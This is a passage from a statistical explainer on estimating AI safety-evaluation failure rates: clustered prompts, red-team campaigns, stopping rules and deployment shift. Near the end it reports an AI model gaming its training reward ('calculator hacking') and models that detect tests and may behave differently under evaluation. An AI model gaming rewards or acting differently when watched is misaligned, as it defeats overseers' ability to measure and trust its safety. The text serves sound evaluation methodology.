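| Similar | Standard | 72% | 5.2 |
| Similar | Adaptive | 93% | 10.8 |
| Dissimilar | Standard | 50% | 7.5 |
| Dissimilar | Adaptive | 93% | 10.7 |

The standard model's coverage was much lower than average for some groups. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, its coverage was 2%, compared with 95% for the adaptive model. For American Indian and Alaska Native students in South Carolina, the figures were 0% and 98%.

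The standard model's low average coverage means it did not fit the population. Yavuz and Kaplan generated the scores with the same group differences in every state, which should have suited the model, but then adjusted the scores to match published averages. That adjustment probably introduced differences the model couldn't represent.

The adaptive model's larger average error comes mostly from groups with three or fewer sampled students. In the dissimilar states, its error for those groups was 22.3 points, compared with 8.5 for the standard model. For groups with more than 30 students, the adaptive model was more accurate, with an error of 5.2 points compared with 6.4. The standard model did better in the smallest groups because their true averages happened to be close to the overall average for their race.

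However, the adaptive model was no more precise in this simulation than estimates based only on each group's own students. It seems to have kept its coverage largely by borrowing very little from other groups. It also doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for each group, and coverage for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students in Nebraska was 87%.

### Borrowing without changing the error rate

In *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, Yu and Hoff (2016) found a way to use other groups' data and still have exactly 95% coverage for every group. Their method changes the tests in the Neyman construction instead of shrinking the estimate.

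Suppose a subgroup's estimate y is normally distributed around the true value θ with a known standard error σ. The equal-tailed test rejects the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of results, but a test that rejects the lowest 4% and the highest 1% has the same total error rate. The analyst can choose a different split for each candidate value. If s(θ) is the share of the 5% assigned to low results, the probability of rejecting the true value is

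0.05 × s(θ) + 0.05 × (1 − s(θ)) = 0.05,

whatever s(θ) is, so coverage is still exactly 95%.

Data from the other subgroups determine the split. Suppose they suggest that θ is close to μ, with a variance of τ². A candidate well above μ is then probably too high, and if so, y will probably be low for that candidate. Assigning nearly all of the 5% to low results gives the test the best chance of rejecting it. For candidates well below μ, the test should assign nearly all of it to high results. Pratt found in 1963 that the shortest intervals, on average over a normal distribution for θ with mean μ and variance τ², come from

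s(θ) = g⁻¹( 2σ(θ − μ)/τ² ), with g(s) = Φ⁻¹(0.05s) − Φ⁻¹(0.05(1 − s)).

The split is even at θ = μ, and the test becomes closer to one-sided as θ moves away from μ in either direction. Yu and Hoff extended the method to unknown standard errors, and Burris and Hoff extended it to models in which neighbouring areas have similar means. They call the intervals "frequentist, assisted by Bayes", or FAB. *Smaller p-values via indirect information* (2019) applies the same principle to a single hypothesis test, choosing the test most likely to reject among those with a fixed error rate.

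The guarantee requires the analyst to estimate μ and τ² without using the subgroup's own data. With 20 subgroups, this means fitting the model 20 times, leaving out a different subgroup each time. If the model is bad, the interval is longer than necessary, but its coverage is still 95%.

With a known standard error, these intervals can be at most 16% shorter than the usual ones, because each end must be at least 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, as in a one-sided test, rather than the usual 1.96. In Burris and Hoff's simulations with 49 areas, the average reduction ranged from 0.4% to 13.2%. In the setting with the largest reduction, empirical Bayes intervals were about 39% shorter than the usual ones, but they had 95% coverage only on average over the areas.

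The method shortens intervals more when the analyst has to estimate the standard error from a few observations. With three observations, the one-sided multiplier is 2.92, which is 32% smaller than the two-sided multiplier of 4.30. Burris and Hoff applied the method to radon levels in homes in 196 US counties, many of which had fewer than ten measurements, and the intervals were 23% to 26% shorter on average.

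Yu and Hoff compared all three methods in 10,000 simulated surveys based on similar data from Minnesota. Intervals from each county's own data had an average width of 2.28 on a log scale, compared with 1.60 for FAB intervals and 1.61 for empirical Bayes intervals. Coverage of the empirical Bayes intervals ranged from about 91% to 98% across counties. The FAB intervals guaranteed coverage in each county and, in these simulations, were no wider on average than the empirical Bayes intervals.

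### What changes for failure counts

Burris and Hoff left counts to future work, and Lei and Si later adapted the method to three approximate intervals for a proportion, including Wald and Wilson. Because counts are whole numbers, many splits lead to the same accepted counts, so there is no longer a single best split. Lei and Si choose the one that gives the shortest interval. Near 0% and 100%, their algorithm tended to choose acceptance ranges that included impossible rates, because these added nothing to the quantity it was minimising, so they added a penalty to discourage this.

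With 100 observations, the penalised version of the Wilson interval gave the best balance of coverage and length. But coverage was only approximately 95%, because the method starts from approximate intervals. Lei and Si also found that better coverage came with wider intervals.

Using exact binomial probabilities restores the coverage guarantee. Suppose data from other subgroups suggest a failure rate of about 4%. In the simplest version, the evaluator rejects candidate rates above 4% only if the failure count is too low for them, and rates of 4% or less only if the count is too high. Each test wrongly rejects the true rate at most 5% of the time, so coverage is at least 95% at every true rate. With 20 prompts and a true rate of 25%, coverage is 97.6%. The intervals for 20 prompts are as follows.

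| Failures | Credible interval, Beta(2, 48) prior | Clopper–Pearson | Exact tests split at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% to 7.8% | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 13.9% |
| 1 | 0.9% to 10.1% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0.3% to 21.6% |
| 5 | 4.2% to 18.0% | 8.7% to 49.1% | 4.0% to 45.6% |

The split tests give shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson when the subgroup resembles the others, but a slightly longer interval after five failures. Their lower limit after five failures is only 4.0%, so they are a poor choice for a red team trying to show that a subgroup is unusually unsafe.

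They also don't help an evaluator who needs only an upper limit. The limit of 13.9% after a clean run is the ordinary one-sided bound for 20 prompts, which requires no data from other subgroups. No method with guaranteed 95% coverage can give a lower limit, because a clean run has a probability of more than 5% at every rate below 13.9%. The credible interval's limit of 7.8% is lower only because the prior assumes high rates are rare.

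### When to use partial pooling

Partial pooling works well when the goal is accuracy over many subgroups. A developer with ten prompts in each of 100 languages could use it to estimate how much failure rates vary between languages, or to decide where to collect more data. The raw rates would be a poor guide because ten prompts can only give multiples of 10%, and many of the highest rates would be due to chance.

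It is much less suitable for showing that a particular subgroup is safe, because shrinkage pulls the estimates for the most dangerous subgroups towards the average and makes them look safer than they are. With a true rate of 25%, 20 prompts and the Beta(2, 48) prior, the estimate averages 10%, and its root-mean-square error is 15 percentage points, compared with 10 for the raw rate. Hoff points out that the outlying groups often matter most, such as counties with dangerous levels of radon.

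Suppose a developer will release a model in a language only if the whole 95% interval for its failure rate in that language is below 20%. If the true rate is 25%, the credible interval from 20 prompts meets this condition whenever there are six or fewer failures, which happens 79% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval meets it only when there are no failures, which happens 0.3% of the time.

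## What happens when prompts are related or sampled repeatedly?

The interval of 8.7% to 49.1% for the less common language treats its 20 prompts as independent draws. Suppose the evaluator wrote four prompts and made five variants of each, and all five failures came from variants of one prompt. If variants of a prompt always pass or fail together, the evaluator has effectively observed one failure in four prompts. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that result is 0.6% to 80.6%.

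Prompts can be related in several ways. Evaluators often write a few attack templates and insert many requests into each, and a template that gets past a model's refusals once will probably do so again. Paraphrases and translations ask for the same thing in different words. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading-comprehension questions about a shared passage, which as a whole may be easy or hard for a model. Repeated responses to one prompt are the extreme case, since only the model's randomness makes them differ.

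Prompts or responses with a common source form a cluster. Failures within a cluster tend to occur together, so the total count varies more between samples than the binomial formula implies. A binomial interval computed from the raw count is then too narrow.

### Exchangeable clusters and exchangeable prompts

With 20 templates and ten variants of each, reordering the templates, or the variants within a template, does not change the joint distribution of the outcomes. Swapping two prompts from different templates does change it, because the swap separates each prompt from the other nine variants of its template. Exchangeability therefore holds for the clusters but not for the individual prompts. Shuffling all 200 prompts into a random order would make them exchangeable, but the number of failures would vary just as much, so the binomial interval would be no better.

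Related prompts lower coverage only if they were sampled together. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts by many authors, with a classifier that was more accurate for some authors than for others. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, ordinary intervals had about 95% coverage, even though the sample contained about 2.6 texts per author. Coverage fell when Anglin drew authors first and then took several texts from each, because the result depended on which few authors were in the sample.

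An evaluator who draws individual prompts at random from a huge log of real traffic can use a binomial interval for the failure rate on that traffic, even if some of the prompts share a template. But a binomial interval isn't valid for a claim about attack templates in general if the test prompts come from 20 templates the evaluator wrote.

### The design effect

Write μ for the failure rate and σ² = μ(1 − μ) for the variance of a single outcome. Two outcomes in the same cluster have a covariance of ρσ², where ρ is the intraclass correlation, and outcomes in different clusters have a covariance of zero. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A cluster of m prompts has m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so its number of failures has variance

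mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With n prompts in equal clusters, adding up the clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey statistics. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would estimate the rate equally well. With 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 200 prompts are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. Even this small correlation has a large effect because each prompt shares it with 24 others. The interval should be √3.4 ≈ 1.84 times as wide as the binomial one.

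The next table shows the effect on 200 prompts. The coverage figures use the normal approximation, so they are rough when failures are rare.

| Prompts per cluster | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Coverage of a nominal 95% binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 84% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 135 | 89% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 59 | 71% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 15 | 41% |

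### Clean runs become more likely

Clustering also raises the chance that a test finds no failures. If the failure rate is 1% and the correlation is 0.1, a cluster of 25 prompts has an 88% chance of producing no failures under the beta-binomial model used earlier for the 20 templates, compared with 78% for 25 independent prompts. With eight such clusters, the chance of no failures is 37%, compared with 13% for 200 independent prompts. The expected number of failures is two in both cases, but clustering more often concentrates failures in one or two clusters, so more samples have none.

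| Intraclass correlation | Chance of no failures in 200 prompts (true rate 1%) | One-sided 95% upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 92% | 31.2% |

Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula a first-order heuristic, because the design effect describes the variance of the count and not its whole distribution. For a correlation of 0.1, the heuristic gives a 55% chance of a run with no failures and an upper limit of 5.0%, while the beta-binomial gives 37% and 3.0%. Kaur recommends reporting both the exact interval from the actual counts and an interval from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

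Since a clean run can't rule out any value of the correlation, the last row is the guaranteed limit. An evaluator can get the same limit without assuming a beta distribution by choosing one prompt at random from each cluster before the test and using only those. This gives eight independent outcomes, each with failure probability μ, so the Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds whatever the correlation is. The method discards most of the data, but no method that works for every correlation can give a lower limit after a clean run.

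### Several responses to each prompt

If an evaluator collects R responses to each prompt, every prompt is a cluster of size R. The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between prompts. It is high if the model nearly always fails on some prompts and never on others, and low if the model is about equally likely to fail on every prompt.

In Zhou and colleagues' programming tests, with five runs per problem, the pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05. Squaring this factor gives a design effect of 4.2, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.8. At that correlation, 1,000 responses to 200 prompts provide as much information as 238 independent responses to different prompts. Collecting more responses to the same prompts would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which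 here is 250.

Repeated responses are more useful when prompts differ little in their failure rates. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.05, five responses to each of 200 prompts give about as much information as 833 independent responses. Repeated responses are also the only way to estimate the failure rate on a particular prompt, or the chance that an attacker succeeds within several tries. But the evaluator has to record which responses belong to which prompt and publish the counts for each prompt.

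### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, omits those counts. It reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts, with five responses to each prompt (1,640 in all). Kaur's interval of 0.33% to 3.09% is for the rate per prompt, but users receive single responses.

If each case is a prompt with at least one harmful response, the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 is between 4 and 20. Treating all 1,640 responses as independent gives an interval of 0.07% to 0.62% for 4 failures and 0.75% to 1.88% for 20. These intervals don't overlap, so not knowing the count matters more than the sampling error in either. Both are also too narrow, because responses to the same prompt are related. According to Kaur, the card reports that in one of the four cases about half of the sampled responses went wrong.

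The rate per response can still be bounded, though not estimated. Let q be the probability that at least one of five responses to a prompt is harmful, and μ the probability that a single response is. Then q is at least μ, because one harmful response is enough, and at most 5μ, because the chance of at least one harmful response can't exceed the sum of the five individual chances. So μ lies between q/5 and q, and the interval for q gives an interval of 0.07% to 3.09% for μ. This interval has at least 95% coverage however strongly the five responses are correlated. That assumes the 328 prompts are independent draws. If many of them use the same attack, even the interval for q is too narrow.

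Readers could have estimated the rate per response if they knew how many of the five responses to each of the four prompts were harmful. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), is even less detailed, reporting only that the model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-team evaluation. Readers can't compute a confidence interval from that ratio without the counts. For example, if the older model had failed on 8 of 328 prompts and the newer one on 4 of another 328, chance could easily explain the difference.

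Kaur also reviewed nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The newest was Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The documents gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate, and none described how the outcomes depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

Newer tests can be much larger. To look for misleading behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them. The precision of a rate estimated from these sessions would depend on how many distinct scenarios they came from. If there were 82 scenarios with 50 sessions each, and a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same scenario, the effective sample size would be about 695.

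### How well do corrected intervals work?

Anglin tested several corrections on a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy for each person came from a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples of each size, with 5 to 50 people per sample and an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. In an AI evaluation, the people would correspond to templates and the classification errors to failures.

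The first correction replaces the sample size n with the effective sample size. The second also allows for the small number of clusters, k, by using

n* = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × (z/t)²,

where z is 1.96 and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The analyst estimates ρ from the data and puts n* into the formula for a Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval. (The latter is the Wald interval with two extra failures and two extra passes.)

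Anglin also tried two versions of the bootstrap. The cluster bootstrap resamples people and keeps all their texts, while the hierarchical bootstrap resamples people and then resamples texts within each person. Both versions in the table include an imaginary extra person with one correct and one incorrect result, which prevents intervals of zero width.

| Nominal 95% interval, about 30 texts per person | Coverage |
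|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, no correction (5 to 50 people) | about 65% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size (20 people) | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom (20 people) | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap (20 people) | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap (20 people) | 94.7% |

The uncorrected figure agrees with the theory, since a design effect of 4.2 implies coverage of about 66%. With only three texts per person, coverage dropped much less, and a bootstrap that ignored the clusters still averaged about 92%. The Wald interval's coverage was too low even with the corrections.

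For 8 failures in 200 prompts, grouped into eight clusters of 25 with a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the full correction reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 40, which widens the Wilson interval from 2.0%–7.7% to 1.0%–15.0%.

The correction works less well for rare failures. Anglin's nested simulations used one population with a 10% error rate, so they don't show how the intervals perform at 1%, where a sample may contain only one or two failures from which to estimate ρ. If the sample contains no failures, the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero, and the analyst has to get a value from somewhere else. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of outcomes in a cluster. With no failures, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval has zero width, like the Wald interval.

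Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals based on the clustered standard error on simulated questions with a beta-binomial structure. In small samples, these intervals had less than the nominal coverage, as did the methods that ignored clustering. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Its average coverage was guaranteed to be correct because the analyst's model and prior matched the simulation, as in their experiment with independent questions. It is more informative that the method also did well when the true accuracies came from other distributions, and when Bowyer and colleagues fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%.

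Even in the fixed-accuracy tests, the strength of the clustering came from the distribution the analyst assumed. Under that distribution, the intraclass correlation averages about 0.6, far above the 0.1 in Anglin's simulation. If an evaluator's prompts had a different correlation or produced no failures, the interval would depend heavily on the prior. The Bayesian interval is still a better default than one that ignores clusters, but its coverage is not guaranteed at a particular failure rate and correlation.

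### Finding clusters automatically

These corrections require the evaluator to know which prompts belong together, but many benchmarks don't record this. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) group prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Their Bayesian model treats the number of groups as unknown and gives all prompts in a group the same success probability.

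One test of grouping related prompts used four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses, with 25 runs of each set on two small models. Grouping reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as groups, so if each group counts as one independent sample, counting prompts overstates the sample size by that factor. This exaggerates the problem if outcomes within a group don't always agree. For example, ten related prompts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent ones, not one.

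Llewellyn and colleagues measured prediction error and predictive density but not coverage, and their intervals are probably unsuitable for a population rate. In one test, the interval that ignored clustering ran from 22% to 40%, while theirs ran from 24% to 28%. Allowing for related prompts should normally widen an interval, but theirs is narrower because it describes the average over the groups in the benchmark, which 25 runs can measure precisely, and leaves out the variation from which groups happened to be included.

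The model also gives every group equal weight, which changes the rate it estimates. If a benchmark has 90 near-identical prompts that never cause a failure and ten unrelated prompts that always do, the failure rate is 10% over prompts but 91% over the 11 groups. Either could be the right target, depending on how common each kind of prompt is in the population. Automatic grouping is most useful as a warning that a benchmark has fewer independent prompts than it seems to.

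### Subgroups built from two or three templates

A language model can write thousands of variants of a template in minutes, so a subgroup built from very few templates can look large. For example, a role-play subgroup might have three templates and 1,000 variants of each. If none of the 3,000 prompts causes a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the average failure rate on variants of those three templates is 0.1%. But for role-play templates in general, the guaranteed upper limit is 63%, the same as for three independent prompts with no failures.

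The gap is large because the three templates could easily be unrepresentative. If 30% of role-play templates always defeat the model and the others never do, the failure rate over the population is 30%. A random sample of three templates has none that defeat the model 34% of the time, and the model then passes all 3,000 prompts. Otherwise the observed failure rate is 33%, 67% or 100%. With 3,000 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson interval around each of these four results is too narrow to include 30%. The interval therefore has zero coverage for the population rate, although it is valid for the three templates.

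The degrees-of-freedom correction is another reason for caution when there are few templates. With a correlation of 0.1 and 100 variants per template, it reduces the effective sample size, n*, to 5.7 prompts for three templates and 0.4 for two. Anglin's simulations never used fewer than five clusters, so even these figures are extrapolations.

Adding templates helps far more than adding variants. Anglin calculates that, at a correlation of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90%, 400 texts give an interval of ±9.3 percentage points with 50 texts per person and ±4.3 points with 10. For the role-play subgroup, using 60 templates once each would take 60 prompts instead of 3,000 and reduce the upper limit after a run with no failures from 63% to 4.9%. But the templates would have to be independent draws from the population of interest, and 60 templates by one writer may all rely on the same few tricks.

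## What happens when prompts are chosen adaptively or differ from those in real use?

Human red-teamers seldom draw prompts at random. After a refusal, they might rephrase the request, try a role-play or build on a half-useful answer, so each prompt depends on the model's last reply. The outcomes are then not exchangeable, meaning that reordering them changes their probability. For example, if a red-teamer stops at the model's first failure, that failure can come after two passes but not before them.

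### One campaign is one trial

Kaur argues that the independent unit in adaptive testing is the campaign, meaning everything one operator tries from start to finish. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the replies to earlier ones, has run one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

Evaluators can repeat a campaign to estimate the probability that a campaign of the same kind finds a failure. This probability depends on the operators' skill, tools and budget as well as on the model, and it isn't a failure rate per prompt. Suppose five operators each run one campaign of 100 probes and none finds a failure. The zero-failure formula gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 45% for the campaign rate. An evaluator who treated the 500 probes as independent prompts would report 0.6% instead. Even the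 45% limit assumes that the operators are independent draws from the attackers of interest, which is false if they are colleagues who share notes.

A campaign that finds nothing is strong evidence of safety only if it would have been much more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing divides the odds by only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, Kaur recommends running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their campaigns succeed against them.

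### Stopping when the result looks good

Evaluators who draw prompts at random can still adapt by using the results so far to decide when to stop. Suppose a developer must show that a model's failure rate is below 1%, and the true rate is exactly 1%. The developer computes the ordinary one-sided 95% upper bound after every prompt and stops as soon as it falls below 1%. The bound can first do so after 299 prompts if there are no failures, after 473 if there is one, and so on.

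| Prompts | Failures allowed | Chance of a false claim if this sample size was fixed in advance | Chance of a false claim by this point with repeated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 5.0% | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 5.0% | 11.8% |

A developer who chooses either 299 or 473 prompts before the test keeps the 5% guarantee. Planning for 299 and extending to 473 after seeing one failure raises the chance of a false claim to 7.6%. A developer who can keep adding prompts without limit is certain to make the false claim eventually, because random fluctuations will at some point exceed any fixed number of standard errors.

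### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence sets, one after each observation, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. For a failure rate μ and a 95% level, the requirement is

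P( μ ∈ Cₙ for every n ≥ 1 ) ≥ 0.95.

The evaluator can then stop whenever they like. If the set at the moment of stopping misses μ, at least one set in the series misses it, and that happens at most 5% of the time. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also proves the converse, that a method with 95% coverage under every stopping rule has at most a 5% chance of ever missing μ, because one of those rules is "stop at the first miss".

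*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple construction that splits the 5% among all possible sample sizes. The set after n prompts gets an error rate of

δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²),

and these rates add up to 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1, then gives an interval of ±√( ln(2/δₙ)/(2n) ) around the observed rate. After 200 prompts, that is ±19.2 percentage points, which is far too wide for rare failures.

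Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use Bayesian tools to get a frequentist guarantee. Their argument also works for independent draws. Divide the prior density at the true rate by the posterior density there. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next prompt always equals its current value. A result called Ville's inequality implies that such a ratio ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The evaluator therefore keeps every rate at which the ratio is below 20. With a uniform prior and x failures in n prompts, these are the rates that satisfy

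(n + 1) C(n, x) θˣ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ > 1/20.

The prior affects the width of the set but not its coverage.

| Method, 200 prompts | 8 failures | No failures | Allows stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.7% to 7.7% | 0% to 1.8% | No |
| Confidence sequence, uniform prior | 0.8% to 10.9% | 0% to 4.1% | Yes |
| Confidence sequence, Hoeffding | 0% to 23.2% | 0% to 19.2% | Yes |

Howard and colleagues found that their best confidence sequence stayed within twice the width of a normal-approximation interval across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. The relative increase can be larger when a run has no failures. With the uniform prior, the developer in the earlier example would need 984 prompts without a failure, instead of 299, to get an upper limit below 1%. A Beta(1, 300) prior, which favours low rates, reduces this to 380, but the developer has to choose it before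 the test. A developer who needs to check the data only twice can instead plan both checks in advance and allow each an error rate of 2.5%.

Confidence sequences can also handle some kinds of adaptive prompting. The uniform-prior version above requires independence and a constant failure rate, but the method of Howard and colleagues requires neither. If the prompts depend on earlier replies, the sequence covers the average failure probability of the prompts actually sent, with each probability conditional on everything that came before that prompt. For a red-teamer's hundred probes, this average describes one operator's choices in one campaign and can't be extended to other attackers.

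An evaluator can select prompts adaptively and still make a claim about a whole benchmark if the selection probabilities are known. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the results of earlier models to predict which questions will be most informative. They then pick questions at random, favoring those predicted to be informative, and correct for the unequal probabilities when they compute the average. Bad predictions widen their confidence sequence but do not invalidate it. However, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules, partly because questions with very small selection probabilities get very large weights.

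### Bayesian stopping rules

Bayesian methods seem to avoid the stopping problem, since a posterior depends on the prior and the data but not on the reason for stopping. Kher, Wu and colleagues (*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, 2026) use this property to decide which prompt in a fixed benchmark to run next. They give each prompt's probability of the desired behaviour its own beta prior, then run the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty. On two agent benchmarks, their method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than uniform sampling to estimate how many tasks had a success probability above a chosen threshold. It gained little on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, because refusal behaviour was the same for nearly all of them.

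*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute for deciding when to stop testing, rather than which prompt to run. The method fits a hierarchical model and usually stops when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. In nine test settings, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores very little. It assumes that the observations are exchangeable and in random order, so it doesn't suit a red-team campaign.

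Neither method guarantees 95% coverage at every failure rate. Kher and colleagues claim only that the posterior stays valid, and its validity depends on their priors and on treating prompts as independent. Pilditch promises that the interval will be narrow but not that it will contain the true value, and reports a simulation in which nominal 94% intervals had about 80% coverage.

In the developer's 1% test, a valid posterior doesn't keep the chance of a false claim to 5%. Suppose the developer uses a uniform prior, and stops and claims a rate below 1% once the posterior probability of such a rate reaches 95%. This rule stops one prompt earlier than the ordinary bound in each row of the table. If the true rate is 1%, the developer makes the false claim about 12% of the time within 912 prompts. The posterior probabilities, like credible intervals, are right only on average over failure rates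 drawn from the prior.

Pilditch includes a safeguard for rare events. If estimated performance is below 1%, the method multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the stopping threshold, which delays stopping. The adjustment applies only near 0%, so it covers rare failures only when the evaluator counts harmful responses as successes. If refusals count as successes, a 1% failure rate appears as 99% performance and the width isn't adjusted.

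### When test prompts differ from real prompts

Even a perfectly run test can only measure failures on the kinds of prompt it includes. If a model refuses every harmful request in English and complies with every one in Welsh, a test with a million English prompts will find no failures. The model's failure rate in real use will equal the share of real requests that are in Welsh, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Finding no failures on one distribution of prompts therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate over another, unless the evaluator assumes something about how the two are related. Kaur gives the general version of this argument.

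One possible assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than M times as common in real use as in the test. Write Q(x) and P(x) for the probabilities of prompt x in the test and in real use, and h(x) for the model's failure probability on it. Then

real rate = Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ M × Σ Q(x)h(x) = M × test rate.

If 200 test prompts produce no failures, the limit of 1.49% becomes 14.9% when M is 10. No finite M would work in the Welsh example, because the test contained no Welsh.

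When the evaluator knows how common each subgroup is in real use, reweighting gives a better answer. The 200-prompt example had 60% direct requests, 30% role-play prompts and 10% prompts in a less common language. Suppose the shares in real use are 40%, 20% and 40%. The estimated failure rate is then

0.4 × 1/120 + 0.2 × 2/60 + 0.4 × 5/20 = 11.0%,

compared with 4% for the original mix. Applying the same weights to the ends of the three Bonferroni intervals gives a range of about 3% to 27% with at least 95% coverage. The range is wide because each prompt in the less common language now counts four times as much as before, and there are only 20 of them.

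Reweighting assumes that each subgroup's failure rate is the same in real use as in the test. In the earlier case, the less common language is really two, with failure rates of 5% and 45%. If all the subgroup's real prompts are in the worse one, the overall failure rate is about 19%, not 11%. The three subgroup counts would not show this error.

Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, once using word frequencies and once using embeddings. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method, but their similarity to the user queries was about 0.06. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020).

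These figures don't show that the benchmarks misrepresent real attacks. Kaur stresses that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, and knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with. An attack benchmark should differ from ordinary conversation. Differences in wording are also only an indirect guide to differences in failure rates.

Companies with access to real conversations can test on those instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half after release, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

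The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" (a way of gaming the reward in training) per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A confidence interval computed from the simulated replies would not account for either source of error.

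### When models recognise a test

A model may also respond differently to the same request if it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a change in behavior undermines reweighting, because the failure rate within each subgroup then differs between the test and real use.

There is good evidence that models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of each of six open-weight models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it is unaware, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also notes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models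 that it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

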